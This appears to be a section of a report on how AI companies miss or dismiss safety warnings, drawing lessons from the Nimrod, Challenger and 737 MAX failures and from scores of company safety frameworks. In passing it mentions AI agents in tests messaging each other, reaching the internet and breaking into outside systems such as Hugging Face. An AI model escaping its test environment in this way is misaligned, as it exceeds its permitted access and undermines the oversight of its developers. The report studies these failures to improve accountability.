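The times are not directly comparable, because OpenAI could restore an old version of ChatGPT overnight, whereas grounding an airliner disrupts airlines around the world. But during both the delay at OpenAI in 2026 and the one at the FAA, people had the relevant evidence and continued anyway. Research on earlier accidents offers several explanations for this.

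### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI has proposed for training runs. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

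Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review into the loss of an RAF Nimrod, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that they were asked to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps.

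Thirty years of flying is real evidence of safety, but conditions had changed. In a speech published as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave listed heavier use of the aircraft, growing maintenance problems as it aged, and budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. An AI developer that relies on two years of releases without a serious incident has a similar problem if its newest model can do things earlier ones could not.

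Haddon-Cave examined one accident in detail and also criticised a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases. Many were long and obscure, and some came from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. He did not measure how often safety cases prevent accidents, so his review is better evidence of how they fail than of their failure rate.

### When warnings seem normal

Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm. Haddon-Cave called this "the normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Using NASA documents and interviews, Vaughan found that engineers had analysed damage to rubber seals on earlier flights and judged it acceptable. Having accepted it before, they saw similar damage on later flights as normal.

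*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their safety policies, describes another of Vaughan's explanations, *structural secrecy*, in which specialisation prevents any part of an organisation from seeing how its deviations add up. OpenAI's crash of 4 July 2026 fits this description, because the leaders who handled it did not connect it with the agents' earlier messages. The responders who let the test continue on 27 June may have grown used to such behaviour or may not have known about the earlier cases.

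These explanations have different remedies. People who have grown used to a fault need a limit they wrote down before the fault became familiar, while people who never heard of it need a shared record of warnings. Vaughan's evidence comes from a single organisation, so it doesn't show which problem is more common at AI companies.

### Checks that would pass anything

Some checks cannot reveal a danger, no matter how carefully people do them. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use *probative blindness* to describe safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted. They found historical examples and also see the problem in everyday safety work.

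Bayes' theorem shows what such a check is worth. Suppose 90% of a company's models are safe, and a review approves 98% of the safe ones and 95% of the dangerous ones. After an approval, the probability that a model is safe is

0.9 × 0.98 / (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.903

The review's approval has raised the probability that the model is safe from 90% to 90.3%. If the review approved only half of the dangerous models, an approval would raise that probability to 94.6%. Executives who see only the word "approved" can't tell these reviews apart.

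OpenAI's April 2025 A/B test was close to the first kind for sycophancy, and so was Boeing's simulator test for the combined effect of the alarms. A blind check is easier to recognise after an accident, but before running a test, developers can ask what result they would expect from a dangerous model. If they would expect the same result from a safe model, they need a different test.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, make a broader claim. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that making operations safer is only part of its purpose. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, lists the four kinds of work in their model. At an AI company, examples might be:

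- social: the chief executive tells staff that safety comes first
- demonstrated: the company publishes a system card
- administrative: staff fill in a release checklist
- physical: engineers cut a test environment off from the internet

Only the last of these examples directly makes it harder for an agent to escape. The others can still help, for instance if an outsider finds an error in the system card.

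*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) provides some evidence for the model. The safety professionals it studied focused on the first three kinds of safety work and found physical safety work hard to do within their organisations. They often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. The study did not cover AI companies, where the people who evaluate models may also have the technical skill to change safeguards.

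### How AI companies score on their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. However, a zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise without disclosing it.

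SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the written promises in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores without new research.

Several of the lowest scores were for parts of the feedback loop. No company scored above 10% for promising to use red-teaming findings in its risk models, and nine scored 10% or less on monitoring for new risks after release. These scores measure what companies promised, and their practice may be better or worse. For example, xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

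For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public information and a company survey. The table compares the index's grades with SaferAI's scores for five companies that appear in both.

| Company | SaferAI: written framework | Future of Life Institute: overall | Future of Life Institute: risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
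| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | F | D- |

Meta and Google DeepMind rank in opposite order in the two ratings. SaferAI credited Meta with more explicit commitments, while the index also covers areas such as research and what companies tell the public.

Neither rating shows whether a feedback loop works inside a company. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet for at least a week, but the experts had no way of knowing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify individual claims.

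No study seems to have scored companies' compliance with the final EU Code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matched companies' documents to a 2025 draft, but explicitly did not judge legal compliance. There are also few outside assessments of companies' own frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes partly to scarce public information and a lack of standardised audits.

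Compliance with a framework can be hard to judge even when the framework is public. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this classification should have triggered special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports that OpenAI disagreed but called its framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report released with the model.

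OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but the company clarified the rule in the same release the rule was supposed to govern, when it had the strongest reason to prefer a lenient reading. The Midas Project claims in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies often fail to keep commitments that conflict with a release. The group looks for violations, so its examples do not show how often companies keep their promises.

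### Forecasts that people later score

A company can make its assessments harder to reinterpret by writing forecasts before a test and scoring them afterwards. Among the eight cases, OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations is the best evidence for this practice, because failed predictions led the researchers to flaws in their simulation.

There are few other estimates to check. SaferAI's estimates of cyber damage have not yet been checked in a comparable way, and its reviewers found that no company's framework included probability or severity scores for its risk models.

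One forecast is rarely enough to judge a forecaster. Suppose a developer makes 20 independent predictions, each with 90% confidence, and 14 come true. If that confidence were justified, the chance of 14 or fewer coming true would be about 1%, so the developer was probably overconfident. If it makes only five predictions and four come true, it learns very little, because a forecaster whose 90% confidence was justified would still miss at least one of five about 41% of the time.

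Developers therefore need to forecast things that happen often. They could predict the next model's test scores, the number of serious alerts in a month, or how long it will take someone to get around a new safeguard. Comparing these forecasts with the results can show whether the people estimating the risk of a catastrophe tend to be too optimistic, though it does not directly measure that risk.

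### Triggers with an owner and a deadline

A forecast is of little use if nobody has to act on it. The FAA estimated about 15 more crashes without having decided what number would ground the aircraft. A trigger should specify a condition, the person responsible, a deadline and an action. For a test of hacking agents, it might read:

*If agents in separate tests exchange messages, or an agent contacts a computer outside its test, the security engineer on duty stops the run within 30 minutes. Only the head of security may restart it, after recording why the agents can no longer do this.*

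Under this rule, OpenAI would have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a developer writing the rule before the attack might have chosen a different condition, or one that set off so many false alarms that staff would have ignored it.

None of the eight cases compares similar organisations with and without triggers, so support for triggers rests mainly on argument and on accidents where they were missing or weak. Companies can also abandon a trigger before it applies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach their red lines.

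### Records of what changed and why

Outsiders can object to a weakened commitment only if they notice it. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of the revision identified the changes. Six had published such an account for at least one revision. These accounts omitted 30% of the 392 material changes and gave only a partial indication of another 34%, such as the type of commitment that had changed.

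Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite contained 86 material changes. The company explained why it had loosened its promise to pause, but its account did not identify 27 of the other changes, even by type. One of those removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the example of doubled progress ("2x") from a threshold for AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

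Zhu does not infer that companies hid changes on purpose. Structural secrecy could explain gaps in a changelog, since the people who write it may know only about the changes they intended. It does not explain why weakened commitments are harder to spot, for which Zhu prefers a theory that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu used Claude models to help code the changes and no other person coded them independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but the overall rates changed by only a few percentage points.

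Zhu recommends that companies list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would improve on the changelog under the EU Code, which can describe changes in general terms. To support a feedback loop, the list should also cover risk estimates and release decisions. An entry could give the date, the new evidence, the old and new estimates, the decision and the person who made it. Zhu's results are good evidence that companies' current accounts are incomplete. Fuller records would plausibly lead to better decisions, but this is unproven.

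### Tests that no longer inform

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both replaced tests that had become too easy. These changes follow from the same arithmetic as the review of safe and dangerous models. Suppose a dangerous model has a 99% chance of passing an easy hacking test and a harmless one has a 97% chance. If analysts initially think there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, a pass raises it only to

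0.3 × 0.99 / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.97) ≈ 30.4%

A harder test that 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass would raise it to about 77%.

A test of safeguards can remain useful even if every recent model has passed, because a later model may fail. GPT-5.5, for example, gave a larger share of bad replies about self-harm than its predecessor, which had done well. Before retiring a test, developers should ask whether any plausible result would still change an estimate or a decision. If they replace it, they should also run the new test on older models, as OpenAI did with its distress tests.

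### Independent staff and outside access

The success of the people who assess a model's risks should not depend on when it is released. In their ethnography, Provan and colleagues found that line managers' objectives prevailed over safety advice. The 737 MAX also illustrates the problem, because Boeing employees approved safety documents on the FAA's behalf. The NRC has kept its precursor analysts independent of licensing since 1998, though there is no direct evidence of how much this improved their estimates.

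Besides formal independence, staff who review safety need expertise, access to evidence and the power to delay a release. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but the official review found that the adviser and the ministry "did not ask some intelligent questions", according to Human Factors 101. The ChatGPT testers who sensed a problem in April 2025 had the expertise, but their doubts had no formal weight. In SaferAI's review, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

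Outside researchers can find things that company staff missed or left out. METR's higher figure for the rate of AI progress at Anthropic is direct evidence that access can change an estimate, though it comes from one company that chose to cooperate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside audits of leading developers, which would require secure access to information that companies do not publish.

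External evaluators would also need the freedom to report what they find. In SaferAI's review, all 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with external evaluation findings. Raw results help only if someone examines them. Evidence of Anthropic's earliest break-ins sat unexamined in its own transcripts for about three months.

### Timing each step from signal to change

To find out where warnings are delayed, a company can record when an event occurred, when someone noticed it, when someone understood its significance and when something changed. After the Lion Air crash, for example, the FAA took 135 days to ground the aircraft. Faster analysis could have saved at most 35 of those days, because the FAA already had its risk estimate during the other 100.

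Averages can hide the delays that matter most. Suppose a company deals with ten minor signals in two days each and leaves a serious one open for 90 days. Its average is

(10 × 2 + 90) / 11 = 10 days

A manager who sees only this figure might be satisfied. A better report would list the oldest unresolved signals and show the serious ones separately.

Staff might also meet the target only on paper, for instance by closing a warning after a superficial change or by starting the clock only once they agree the warning is serious. The company should therefore start timing at the first alert and later check whether the change worked. None of the AI companies in these cases is known to publish such figures, so the case for this practice rests on argument. The practice would at least make the others easier to evaluate.

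### Would more procedure make things worse?

Each of these practices creates work that can become a paper exercise, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave, a judge, blames military safety cases for a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite similar criticism, along with studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective for regulatory oversight. Procedures also take time from other safety work, as Anthropic found when it had to repeat its main tests every three months. A company that adds another form after every incident may slow its engineers without improving its safeguards.

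Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping a version of safety cases but calling them "Risk Cases", which directs attention to what could go wrong. Some procedures also save time. If staff already know that a certain alert stops a test, they do not have to call a meeting at night to decide. A long report justifying a decision that executives have already made does not save time.

Companies should therefore drop procedures that do not affect tests, estimates or decisions, unless they would reveal a problem if there were one. A monitoring check that has never raised an alert, for example, may still be worth keeping.

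Existing research does not show how much procedure is best. *Safety Cases* asks which research methods could show whether safety cases work, and Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, say that their field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress. AI developers could produce some of the missing evidence by planting faults, as SaferAI did with one of its reviewers. A developer could weaken a safeguard in a test copy of a model, or remove a crucial alert from a set of records, and see whether reviewers notice. If a two-day review catches as many planted faults as a two-month one over enough trials, the developer has a good reason to shorten the process.
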